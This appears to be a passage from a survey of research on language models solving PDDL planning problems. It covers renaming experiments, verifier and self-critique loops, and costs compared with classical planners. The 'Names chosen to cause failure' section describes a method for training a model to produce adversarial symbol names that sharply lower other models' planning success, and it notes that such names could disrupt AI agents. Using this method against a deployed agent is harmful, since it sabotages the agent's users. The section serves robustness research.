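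DeepSeek V3 and R1 are a natural pair for studying the effect of training, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model using reinforcement learning. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) compares the two, though the models wrote heuristics for a search program rather than plans. The search solved 283 of 720 tasks with V3's heuristics and 373 with R1's. Of the 90 extra tasks, 69 were in Blocksworld and Spanner, which can both be solved with simple recipes, but R1's heuristics did not follow those recipes. In Blocksworld, for instance, the code counted misplaced blocks and any blocks piled on top of them. R1 also reasons at length before answering, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its training from that of its longer reasoning.

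Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested reinforcement learning on plans directly. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on solved problems from ten competition domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none of the 500 problems in two unseen domains. They then continued training an early version of the model with reinforcement learning, using VAL to score its plans. A valid plan earned a reward of 1, an executable plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, and an illegal action incurred a penalty of 0.1. The model plateaued after half as many passes through the data as before, but it still produced no valid plans in the unseen domains.

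So reinforcement learning on valid plans isn't enough by itself, at least for a model this small trained on so few domains. Something else clearly helps the large commercial models, since GPT-5 solved Childsnack tasks with only Gripper and Logistics examples in the prompt. It could be their size, the breadth of their training, or their longer reasoning. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these factors, because developers rarely publish their training problems and usually release all the changes together.

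Whether a domain has a simple solution strategy explains part of the variation in GPT-5's results. GPT-5 did best in Spanner, which has one, and solved a third of the tasks in Sokoban, which has no known one. But Blocksworld has one of the easiest strategies in planning, and GPT-5 solved fewer than half of its tasks. On problems with hundreds of blocks, carrying out the strategy is harder than knowing it.

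### Cost and guarantees

Corrêa and colleagues tested models on 720 tasks, counting both sets of names. They spent about $100 on GPT-5, or roughly 14 cents per task, and $9 on DeepSeek R1, or just over one cent per task. o1-preview had cost 42 cents per problem, on problems with at most five blocks, so the cost per problem fell even though the problems were far larger.

Even when a reasoning model ties a classical planner in coverage, it needs far more hardware. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while running DeepSeek R1 takes an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of memory on graphics processors. The researchers describe the models as orders of magnitude less efficient than planners.

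A planner and a language model with the same score can still fail in different ways. When LAMA runs out of time, it returns nothing. A language model can return a plan that looks fine but contains an illegal action on line 300. VAL will catch the error, but it needs the same PDDL files that a planner reads, so anyone who can use it to check the model's plan could also run a planner. If VAL rejects the plan, the user still doesn't know whether a valid one exists.

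The case for using a model directly is therefore strongest where planners run out of time. In the robotics paper *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and all 48 in Grippers, a domain about moving objects with robot arms, in about 102 seconds each. Fast Downward solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers within its limit of 300 seconds. But the researchers chose the problems to be hard for classical planners, so the scores are weak evidence of which system would do better on a typical problem.

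### Less favourable results

Goebel and Zips reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2025. They tested nine models on 93 problems from five older competition domains. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did best, each solving 63.4%. Fast Downward, running LAMA's search, solved 97.8% within a ten-minute limit.

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. All nine models date from June 2024 to February 2025, before GPT-5 and well before Gemini 3.1 Pro.

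Results also depend on the choice of domains. Across the Blocksworld, lift and satellite domains, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking solved 57 of 60 problems and o1 solved 54. Almost all the remaining failures were in two other domains, Barman and Tidybot. In Barman, a robot mixes drinks and must track which glasses and shakers are clean, and Fast Downward's plans averaged 99 actions. o1 solved 4 of 14 problems there, and no other model solved more than one. In Tidybot, robots clear up a house where objects get in each other's way, and no model solved more than one of the 19 problems. Corrêa and colleagues used neither domain. A current model's scores on both would show how much its success depends on the researchers' choice of domains.

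The prompts differed too. Goebel and Zips gave no solved examples. They asked for each action in a structured format, with a reason and a statement confirming the reasoning. This format makes a 99-action plan very long, and the two Gemini models sometimes hit their output limit before producing a plan. o1 sometimes decided that a solvable problem had no solution.

Output limits can distort newer studies in the same way. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer and gave no worked examples. If that limit included reasoning tokens, a model using 47 of them per action, Gemini 3 Pro's rate, would reach it after about 43 actions, before writing any of the plan. Low scores under such a limit would be weak evidence about what a reasoning model can do with a higher one.

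### Shortest plans

When models have to find the shortest plan, the results depend heavily on how the problems are built.

Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in which each starting tower contained at most one block that the goal mentioned. The goal was to stack those blocks into a new tower. The length of the shortest plan is then

$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot \mathrm{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1),$$

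where $T$ is the set of goal blocks and $\mathrm{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of $b$. Every covering block costs two actions to move to the table, and every goal block except the bottom one costs two actions to stack. In their smallest mixed problem, with 50 blocks, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the minimum is $14 + 6 + 2 = 22$ actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. On problems with about 25 or more goal blocks, LAMA either failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems. However, both planners had only 60 seconds, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

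These problems can also be solved optimally with a fixed procedure, clearing each goal block and then stacking them in order, and the overlapping deadlocks that make optimal Blocksworld hard never arise. When each tower contained two goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for about 58% of the problems, but only 10% of its answers were optimal, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% too long. On the simpler version, 21% of its answers were optimal. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision".

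A language model can also help find shortest plans without writing any plan itself. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a heuristic for each domain, and the search algorithm A* used it to find plans. A* is sure to return a shortest plan if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal, so GPT-5.6 Sol also had to prove that each heuristic met this condition. It wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

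It succeeded in all 13 domains. Given five minutes per task, the search solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, and Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. The Spanner domain accounts for 42 of the 60 extra tasks, and Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten competition domains. The team also wrote three new domains, which the model could not have seen in public training data. On 270 tasks from these domains, the search solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

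Writing a heuristic and its proof cost $17.30 per domain on average and took about 70 minutes. The planner can then use them on any number of tasks without calling the model again, as long as the tasks meet the proof's assumptions. For someone with thousands of deliveries to plan, this is much cheaper than paying a model for each plan.

### Models since Gemini 3.1 Pro

*LeanPlan* measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol writes search code, which is a different skill from writing a 500-step plan in one go. The best recent evidence on models' own plans comes from *MindTopo* (2026), which doesn't use PDDL. It tests reasoning and planning about topology, or how things connect to and enclose one another. On its planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%.

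Every model scored lower on the benchmark's planning tasks than on its reasoning tasks, but the gap was much smaller for the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning score was 22% of its reasoning score, while GPT-6 Astra's was 84%. These planning tasks are too different from the competition domains to predict scores there. Still, a model that roughly matched the best classical planners in early 2026 was far behind the strongest models on these tasks by September, so the 245 competition tasks it solved probably understate what the best models can now do.

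## Do models plan as well when familiar names are removed?

GPT-4 solved 206 of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, but only 26 when misleading words replaced the familiar names. Three years later, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 competition tasks with the original names and 14 fewer when random strings replaced them. Researchers have taken the first result as evidence that models don't plan, and the second as evidence that they now do. Both interpretations need some care. Renaming makes a problem harder to read, so a lower score may not mean worse planning. It also leaves the problem's structure intact, so a model may still recognize a well-known puzzle.

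### Why the names should make no difference

The names in a PDDL file are only labels. Here is the action for picking up a block, first with ordinary names and then with numbered labels like those that Debnath and colleagues used:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))

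(:action act1
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (pred1 ?x) (pred2 ?x) (pred3))
  :effect (and (pred4 ?x) (not (pred1 ?x))
               (not (pred2 ?x)) (not (pred3))))
```

Every state, action and solution has an exact counterpart in the renamed version. If $f$ is the list of replacements and $P$ is the original problem, then

$$\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle \text{ solves } P \iff \langle f(a_1), \dots, f(a_n) \rangle \text{ solves } f(P).$$

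Renaming doesn't make the problem harder, because the shortest plan has the same length in both versions and a classical planner searches the same states. If a model does worse on the renamed version, the cause must be how it reads the problem.

Renaming only works if every name gets its own replacement. If "clear" and "holding" both became "zap", the rules would change. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) therefore removed duplicate names and ran a solver on every renamed problem before giving it to a model. They explain the purpose of the test with two imaginary planners, one that keeps track of the state and one that follows word associations, such as "holding" coming after "picking up". Only renaming would tell them apart, because both could get the same score on ordinary problems.

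The choice of new names also matters. Random strings remove the meaning but are awkward to copy, because a model splits them into many tokens. Unrelated English words are easier to copy, but they bring in meanings that have nothing to do with their roles. Misleading words suggest something false about the role. In Mystery Blocksworld, for example, the state of holding a block is called "pain", which sounds like something to avoid, but no plan can move a block without holding it. Numbered labels such as `act1` and `pred3` hide the least, since they still show which names are actions and which are facts.

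It isn't clear which kind of renaming is hardest. OpenAI's o1-preview did better with Mystery Blocksworld's misleading words than with new random strings, but its training data may have included the Mystery words, or the strings may have been harder to read.

### Renaming a few symbols at a time

Most studies rename everything or nothing. Debnath and colleagues instead took 40 Blocksworld problems, each solvable in ten actions or fewer, and made five versions of each, with a growing share of the actions and facts renamed. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary open-weight model, on all five versions.

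| Share of names replaced | Valid plans (of 40) | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26–55% |

The model attempted every problem, although the prompt allowed it to answer that no plan existed. The extra failures came from malformed actions and from actions whose preconditions did not hold. A plan also failed if it used a name from outside the renamed domain, so a model that recognized the original domain and wrote "stack" instead of `act3` got no credit.

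The effect is a difference of 11 problems, for one model in one domain. The intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly, and the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret. The evidence is a little stronger than the intervals suggest, though, because the same 40 problems appear in every row.

Another test in the paper shows why that matters. The same model solved 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of 40 Mystery problems, but the researchers had generated the two sets separately, so the difference may reflect easier problems rather than a benefit from renaming. On problems with ordinary names, the model's scores in the two tests differed by 37.5 percentage points, more than the effect of renaming.

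### Names chosen to cause failure

Obadinma and Zhu wanted to know how much deliberately chosen names could lower a model's performance. They trained a small model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to invent such names, and called it Symbolic-Swapper.

They first fine-tuned the small model on 500 sets of names that had already caused a target model to fail at least 60% of the time. Then they used reinforcement learning. In each round, the small model proposed four complete sets of names. A program put each set into a randomly chosen problem, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, tried to solve it. If the plan failed, the reward was

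$$r = 2 + 0.5\,(1 - \text{similarity}) - 0.1\,m,$$

where similarity measures how close the new names are in meaning to the originals, on average, and $m$ is the number of duplicate, missing or unchanged names. If the plan succeeded, only the penalty for faulty names applied. After some of the failures, another model read DeepSeek's reasoning and wrote a short note on which names had caused trouble. The small model received one of these notes, picked at random, with its next prompt.

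The tests covered Blocksworld and two tasks on a small grid. In Go To Object, an agent walks to an object of a given colour. In Unlock, it fetches a key and opens a door. The table gives the share of valid plans when the models answered in one go. The researchers produced the "deceptive names" by asking the same small model, before training, for confusing names.

| Model | Task | Original names | Random English words | Deceptive names | Symbolic-Swapper |
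|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Unlock | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| | Go To Object | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| | Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini | Unlock | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| | Go To Object | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| | Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Unlock | 59% | 47% | 50% | 26% |
| | Go To Object | 92% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| | Blocksworld | 91% | 28% | 48% | 22% |
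| gpt-oss-120b | Unlock | 83% | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| | Go To Object | 98% | 94% | 88% | 81% |
| | Blocksworld | 93% | 21% | 41% | 12% |

The fall of over 70% that the paper highlights describes the worst cases. On Unlock, the success rates of DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini each fell by more than four-fifths. The largest fall, from 98% to 3%, came when DeepSeek R1 had to write a formal version of the Unlock problem and then write code to solve it.

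None of the four models in the table was used in the training, so the harmful names transfer to other models, though often with less effect. For example, gpt-oss-120b still solved 81% of the Go To Object problems. In Blocksworld, the training added little for three of the four models, because random dictionary words had already caused most of the drop in performance. For the same three models, the untrained model's deceptive names did less harm than random words, perhaps because a small model asked for confusing names produces ones too close to the original meaning.

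### What the harmful names do

In one Blocksworld problem that DeepSeek R1 failed, the name for one block being on another was "suddenlyfurnacesundermine". Two of the four blocks were called "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically", which are easy to mix up regardless of what they mean. The model's reasoning included the line "Perhaps the objects are not what I think." Its final plan began by lifting a block off another block that it wasn't sitting on.

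The length of the names alone doesn't explain the failures. On Go To Object, the names that worked best as attacks averaged 11 characters, while those that didn't work averaged 16. A clearer sign of failure was that the model checked its work less. DeepSeek R1's reasoning contained about 34 words and phrases such as "wait" or "but" when it succeeded with a set of names, and about 4 when it failed. The difference was smaller in Blocksworld, at 68 versus 43.

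The researchers then had the target model guess an ordinary name for each symbol, put its guesses into the problem, and had it plan again. On Go To Object, o4-mini's success rose from 60% to 98%. In Blocksworld, o4-mini rose from 40% to 64% and DeepSeek R1 from 33% to 55%, still far below their scores with the original names. By another model's assessment, the two models had recovered the meaning of only about half of the Blocksworld names.

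Obadinma and Zhu conclude that models understand the disguised domain but can't plan in it directly. This explanation fits the Go To Object results well, but the Blocksworld results less well. It also fits GPT-4's failure with Mystery Blocksworld, where the model had a key to the names but had to translate and plan in the same answer. However, the guessed names were also shorter and easier to tell apart, which could have helped even where the guess was wrong. Rewriting the same problems with labels like `a1` and `p1` would show how much of the recovery came from the names' meaning.

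Few people will plan with names like these, but arbitrary names do occur in real work. Obadinma and Zhu mention software functions with generated names and office workflows that label every step with a long identifier. Someone who could change those names might disrupt an AI agent without altering the software itself. For most tasks, though, names are informative and a sensible planner should use them, so a drop in performance after renaming does not always indicate a defect.

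### When meaningless symbols helped

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) found that renaming sometimes improved results. The models wrote Python programs to solve problems in a domain, instead of writing the plans directly. The researchers replaced every name with a short label, so "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)".

Some of the programs guided a search by estimating the distance to the goal. With meaningless labels, these solved at least three more problems (out of 90) in three domains and at least three fewer in two. Other programs, which chose the next action directly, did better in one domain and worse in two (Blocksworld and Satellite), but still solved every problem in three. Chen and colleagues call the finding surprising and don't claim to explain it.

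The task may explain part of the difference in results. A model that writes a program has to work out the rules only once, and the program then keeps track of the state, while a model that writes a 200-step plan has to use the unfamiliar names correctly at every step. Short labels are also much easier to copy than random strings.

Chance could also explain the difference. For each domain and naming style, the researchers generated 30 programs of each type with three models and kept the one that did best on small training problems. In half of the domains, the chosen search program came from a different model after the names were changed. For the lift domain, Miconic, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the chosen program in 1.5 seconds with ordinary names, while DeepSeek R1 wrote the one with labels in just over six minutes. A gap of three problems between two programs chosen this way is weak evidence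 that the labels themselves helped. The result still counts against the idea that models can only work with meaningful words.

### The extra work of reading

The pick-up action above shows how renaming adds work. One of `pred1` and `pred2` means "clear" and the other means "on the table", but the action doesn't show which is which, because picking up a block requires both conditions and then removes them. A reader has to compare it with the stacking or unstacking action to find out, which wouldn't be necessary with ordinary names.

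Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro needed many more reasoning tokens for renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. It may therefore have failed some of these tasks because it ran out of tokens, rather than because it could not reason without familiar words.

Even trivial changes to the text can make a model plan less well. Belcamino and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model again with new names in every problem, so that it could not learn what any particular name meant. Its success on new problems from the training domains fell from 82.9% to 71.4%. In a separate run, they kept the names but removed the step numbers, brackets and end marker from the plans. Success fell to 72.2%, almost as large a drop.

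Both changes alter how the text splits into tokens, and the researchers warn that this may explain part of each drop. Scores for individual domains were also unstable. With ordinary names, the Blocksworld score was 96% after one pass through the training data, 50% after two and 90% after three.

### Recognising a disguised puzzle

If a model does well on renamed problems, it may still have recognised the puzzle. It can't have memorised the new names if they are freshly generated random strings, but renaming leaves the pattern of preconditions and effects unchanged. Someone who knows Sokoban can recognise it from a grid and a rule about pushing. A model that does the same could apply whatever it remembers about the game, and its score would then partly measure memory, which the renaming was meant to rule out.

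Corrêa and colleagues checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning identified the original domains behind the random strings. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Renaming reduced the number of solved tasks by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. If recognition were raising the renamed scores, the unrecognised domains should have shown a larger drop.

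This is good evidence that recognition isn't the main reason for Gemini's high score, but it doesn't rule out memory. A model could use a familiar pattern without naming the puzzle in its reasoning. All eight domains are public, so the model may have learned from worked solutions to any of them.

### New rules instead of new names

Domains with new structure test whether a model can work out a strategy for rules it has never seen, which renaming can't test. The best example is again Belcamino and colleagues' small model. Renaming lowered its score by 11.5 percentage points, but it scored zero in the two unseen domains, even with ordinary names. Its plans there were well formed and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the model could follow the new rules but couldn't work out a strategy for reaching the goal.

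A program can produce new domains in bulk. *Reasoning Core* (2025), a collection of generated reasoning problems for training models, creates random objects, actions, preconditions and effects instead of reusing domains like Blocksworld. The new domains can still be easy, however. Its published example has a single action with no preconditions, and the solution is to apply it to two objects. Test designers would need to measure difficulty separately, for instance by the length of the shortest plan.

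Debnath and colleagues also wrote three domains from scratch, including one about bringing supplies to victims in different rooms, but used them to test estimates of difficulty rather than models' plans. A fuller experiment would test models on old and new domains of similar difficulty, each with ordinary names and with meaningless ones. A model that relied on word meanings would do worse with meaningless names in both kinds of domain, while one that relied on remembered procedures would do worse in the new domains even with ordinary names.

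A small change to a familiar domain could also work. Suppose that putting a block down in Blocksworld no longer makes the fact "on the table" true. Picking the block up requires that fact, so the hand can never lift it again. Suppose also that A starts on B, with C beside them, and the goal is A on C. The usual method of unstacking everything and rebuilding leaves A stuck on the table, but a planner that works from the stated rules can move A straight from B to C in two actions.

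## What does an external checker or planner add?

When a model's usual method fails, as it would in the altered Blocksworld, a program could send VAL's error message back to the model, prompt it for another plan, and repeat until a plan passes.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed this kind of loop and named it LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

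1. The model reads the problem and writes a complete plan.
2. If a checking program needs the plan in another format, a model converts it.
3. Critics test the plan. Hard critics check whether it is correct, for example whether every precondition holds or the cost stays within a budget. Soft critics judge things like style, and can be language models themselves.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the loop returns it and stops.
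5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop gives up after a set number of rounds.

Any plan the loop returns is valid as long as the hard critics' rules are right, however poor the model is at planning. But the loop may end without a plan, because it can only accept what the model proposes. If the problem is impossible, the loop simply runs until it reaches its round limit.

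Kambhampati and colleagues recommend the loop for problems that don't fit a classical planner's language, such as planning a space mission where several teams each check the plan for different faults.

GPT-4's Blocksworld score rose from 34% to 82% with VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback. The model reached 70% in Logistics but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where it seldom proposed anything close to a working plan.

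### Feedback or just more attempts?

Some of the gain comes simply from trying more than once. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

The verifier makes the extra attempts useful. Without it, the user has ten plans, about seven of them wrong, and no way to tell which.

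But a 30% score could also mean that the model always solves the same 30 problems out of 100 and never solves the others. Then ten attempts still solve only 30%. In general, if the model has chance $p_i$ on problem $i$, the expected share of $n$ problems solved within $k$ independent attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

If a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance on the other half, it averages 30% on the first attempt but reaches only 50% after ten. For a given first-attempt score, repetition helps most when every problem has the same chance of being solved. A loop that scores higher than repetition would in that case has probably also gained something from the feedback.

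In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran o1-preview in a verifier loop for up to ten rounds, stopping early when the score levelled off. The table's last column gives the equal-chance figure, calculated from the first-attempt score and the number of rounds.

| Test set | Alone | With verifier | Rounds | Equal-chance figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more actions | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% |
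| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% |

In Blocksworld, the loop did better than equal, independent attempts would have, which suggests that VAL's criticism helped. In Sokoban it did worse, so the model probably could not solve some of the problems however often it tried. In the two travel tests it did about as well, which could mean that the criticism did nothing, or that it helped on some problems while the model could not solve others. A run with retries but no criticism would distinguish these explanations.

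An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), did vary the feedback. GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld problems in one attempt, 74% when told only that a plan was wrong, and 86% when also told the first error. Listing every error did not raise the score further. The scores with feedback come from only 50 problems, so the gap between 74% and 86% is six problems. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reliably rejecting wrong plans and letting GPT-4 try again.

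Extra rounds raise the total cost, but often don't add much to the cost per solved problem. On the hard Blocksworld set, o1-preview's total cost rose from $52 to $139, while its cost per solved problem fell from $2.00 to $1.29. In Sokoban, its cost per solved problem rose from $6.13 to $8.47. The weaker o1-mini gained much less from the loop, improving from 0.9% to 10% on hard Blocksworld and from 10.9% to 12.7% in Sokoban.

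All the "with verifier" scores measure the whole system, including the verifier. The 98.2%, for instance, is the score of o1-preview combined with a program that encodes the exact rules of Blocksworld.

### Can a model check its own plans?

A language model could also act as the critic, removing the need for a formal verifier such as VAL. The 2023 study tried this with GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in one attempt, 55 with its own criticism and 88 with VAL's. The paper's description of self-criticism as harmful is true only in comparison with VAL. The 15-problem gain over a single attempt may come more from the extra attempts than from the criticism.

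GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, and 38 of those were invalid. It rejected only 7 of the 45 invalid final plans, but this overstates its leniency because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. The final plans therefore include every mistaken approval but few of the bad plans it had rejected earlier. In graph colouring, self-criticism lowered GPT-4's score because the model sometimes rejected a correct answer and then settled on a wrong one.

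A Google DeepMind study, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), found much larger gains with models from October 2024. The researchers told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. This is VAL's procedure carried out in text. The self-critique loop ran for up to ten rounds.

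| Model and test | Alone | Own criticism | True validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld (2023 study) | 40% | 55% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, larger Logistics problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

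For the problems with 3–5 blocks and for Mystery Blocksworld, the model judged each plan five times and the majority decided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, from 68% to 89.5% on the 3–5 block problems.

Most of the gain came from telling the model to verify every action. On validation problems with 3–7 blocks, Gemini's score rose from about 56% to 79.5% with the full procedure, but reached only 57.5% when the prompt asked for a check without that instruction. The 2023 study did not specify the form of the criticism, which may partly explain its poor result.

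In the Mystery Blocksworld row, Gemini's own criticism worked as well as a perfect validator, but the score stayed below 40% with either one. Gemini mainly struggled to propose a valid plan, and better checking could not fix that.

These tests don't include the strongest current models. Reasoning models already check their work in their chain of thought, so a separate round of criticism may add less for them. Training can also improve checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own answers to general reasoning problems much more accurately after practicing verification. This is consistent with Kambhampati and colleagues' view, since they expected poor criticism only from models that hadn't been trained on corrections.

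The general claim that models can't improve plans by criticising them is therefore out of date. But models can still accept invalid plans, and this accounted for most of the checking errors in the DeepMind study.

### Other ways to divide the work

In LLM-Modulo, the model writes plans and a program checks them. Several other methods also combine a model with a program, but they differ in what happens when the model makes a mistake.

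| The model writes | An ordinary program | A mistake by the model can cause |
|---|---|---|
| A formal description of the problem | Searches for a plan | A valid plan for the wrong problem |
| A program that solves a whole domain | Runs it on each problem | Wandering that never reaches the goal |
| A heuristic | Searches, using the heuristic as a guide | A slower search |
| One action at a time | Applies each action and updates the state | An illegal action or a dead end |

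A language model can translate a request into PDDL or logic and leave the planning to a solver. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with direct planning in Blocksworld. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plans itself, it solved at most 20% of problems with 30 blocks. When it translated the problems for a solver, it scored 100% on problems with up to 100 blocks.

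The two scores measure different things. The planner ran out of time on the largest problems, so the researchers compared Gemini's PDDL file with a reference file and counted a perfect match as a success. The 100% score therefore shows that Gemini could write the problem in PDDL, even where the planner could not solve it in time. Gemini received the domain file, so it only had to write the objects, initial state and goal.

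A translation error can get past the verifier. In Sussman's anomaly, if the model leaves "B on C" out of the goal, the planner returns a correct four-action plan that moves C to the table and puts A on B. VAL checks the plan against the same faulty file and accepts it, but the user doesn't get the full tower. In the error analysis of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder, 57% of outputs lacked part of the goal and 64% contained extra facts about the starting state.

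Translating one sentence at a time fixed most of this, raising Qwen's score at 100 blocks from 30% to 100%. But that works only if the description spells out every fact. People tend to write things like "there are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack", and a short description like that takes tens of thousands of lines of PDDL to express. Jiang and colleagues therefore had models write a short Python program that generates the PDDL file. With this method, the strongest models made no mistakes on the main test set.

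Having a model write input for a planner isn't always better than having it choose actions directly. *PDDLEGO* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo in text games where the player has to explore to learn the surroundings. In a coin-finding game, the model succeeded 94% of the time by choosing actions directly and 78% by updating a PDDL file for a planner. In the harder cooking game, it never succeeded by choosing actions directly, but succeeded 46% of the time with the PDDL method.

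In the study by Chen and colleagues, some of the Python programs for a whole domain pick each action from a list of the legal ones. The surrounding code replaces any illegal choice with a random legal one and returns a plan only after reaching the goal, so every plan it returns is valid without a separate check by VAL.

A search program can track the state and apply the rules while the model only supplies a heuristic, which helps the program decide where to look first, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in *LeanPlan*. A bad heuristic can't make an invalid plan look valid, because the search still applies the real rules. However, it could make the search miss a solution by wrongly marking a state as a dead end. Chen and colleagues prevent this in their own search by replacing dead-end marks with a large number, so the search tries those states later instead of discarding them.

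**Acting step by step.** An agent can also act in a simulator that keeps track of the PDDL state. This should be no harder than planning in advance, since the agent could write a whole plan first and then carry it out. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) proved this for its own test but found that acting step by step was harder in practice. GPT-4o, the best of four older models without reasoning training, solved 31 of 40 tasks by planning in advance and only 16 by acting step by step.

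The simulator ended each run at the first illegal action, and about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended that way. The agents could query the current state at any time, but did so before only 7% of their actions. A critic that used the same model to review each action didn't help either. GPT-4o solved 14 tasks with it. The critic had only the agent's observations and couldn't query the state.

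A simulator that explains errors and lets the agent continue is a fairer test of what feedback adds. Bohnet and colleagues reprint results from such a test, AutoPlanBench. In six of nine domains, agents that got feedback at every step did better than models that planned in advance with chain of thought, and in two they did worse.

### Travel requests in ordinary language

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought automatic checking to requests in everyday English. Its 1,225 requests are for trips of three, five or seven days. A typical request might set a budget, ask for a private room and rule out flights. The agent searches a closed database of about four million records on flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary.

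GPT-4 converts the itinerary into a structured form, and scripts check it. Eight rules cover common sense, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice and staying in the right city each day. Five more cover what the traveller asked for, such as the budget or type of room. The final pass rate counts only itineraries that satisfy every applicable rule. People wrote a working plan for each request, taking 12 minutes on average, so a perfect score is possible.

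GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6% of requests in the original tests, and the other four models succeeded on none. Some failures occurred because the models used the search tools badly. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview all the necessary information in the prompt, it succeeded on 10%.

Later systems do much better, according to Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), *State-Centric Decision Process*, and *TriFlow* (2025). In the table, ReAct is a simple loop of reasoning and acting, while ATLAS, SDP and TriFlow add more structure around the model.

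| System | Language model | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | GPT-4 | 0.6% |
| All information in the prompt | o1-preview | 10% |
| The same, with a verifier loop | o1-preview | 65% |
| ReAct | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.2% |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4% |
| SDP | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.7% |
| SDP | GPT-4o | 65.6% |
| TriFlow | GPT-4o | 91.1% |

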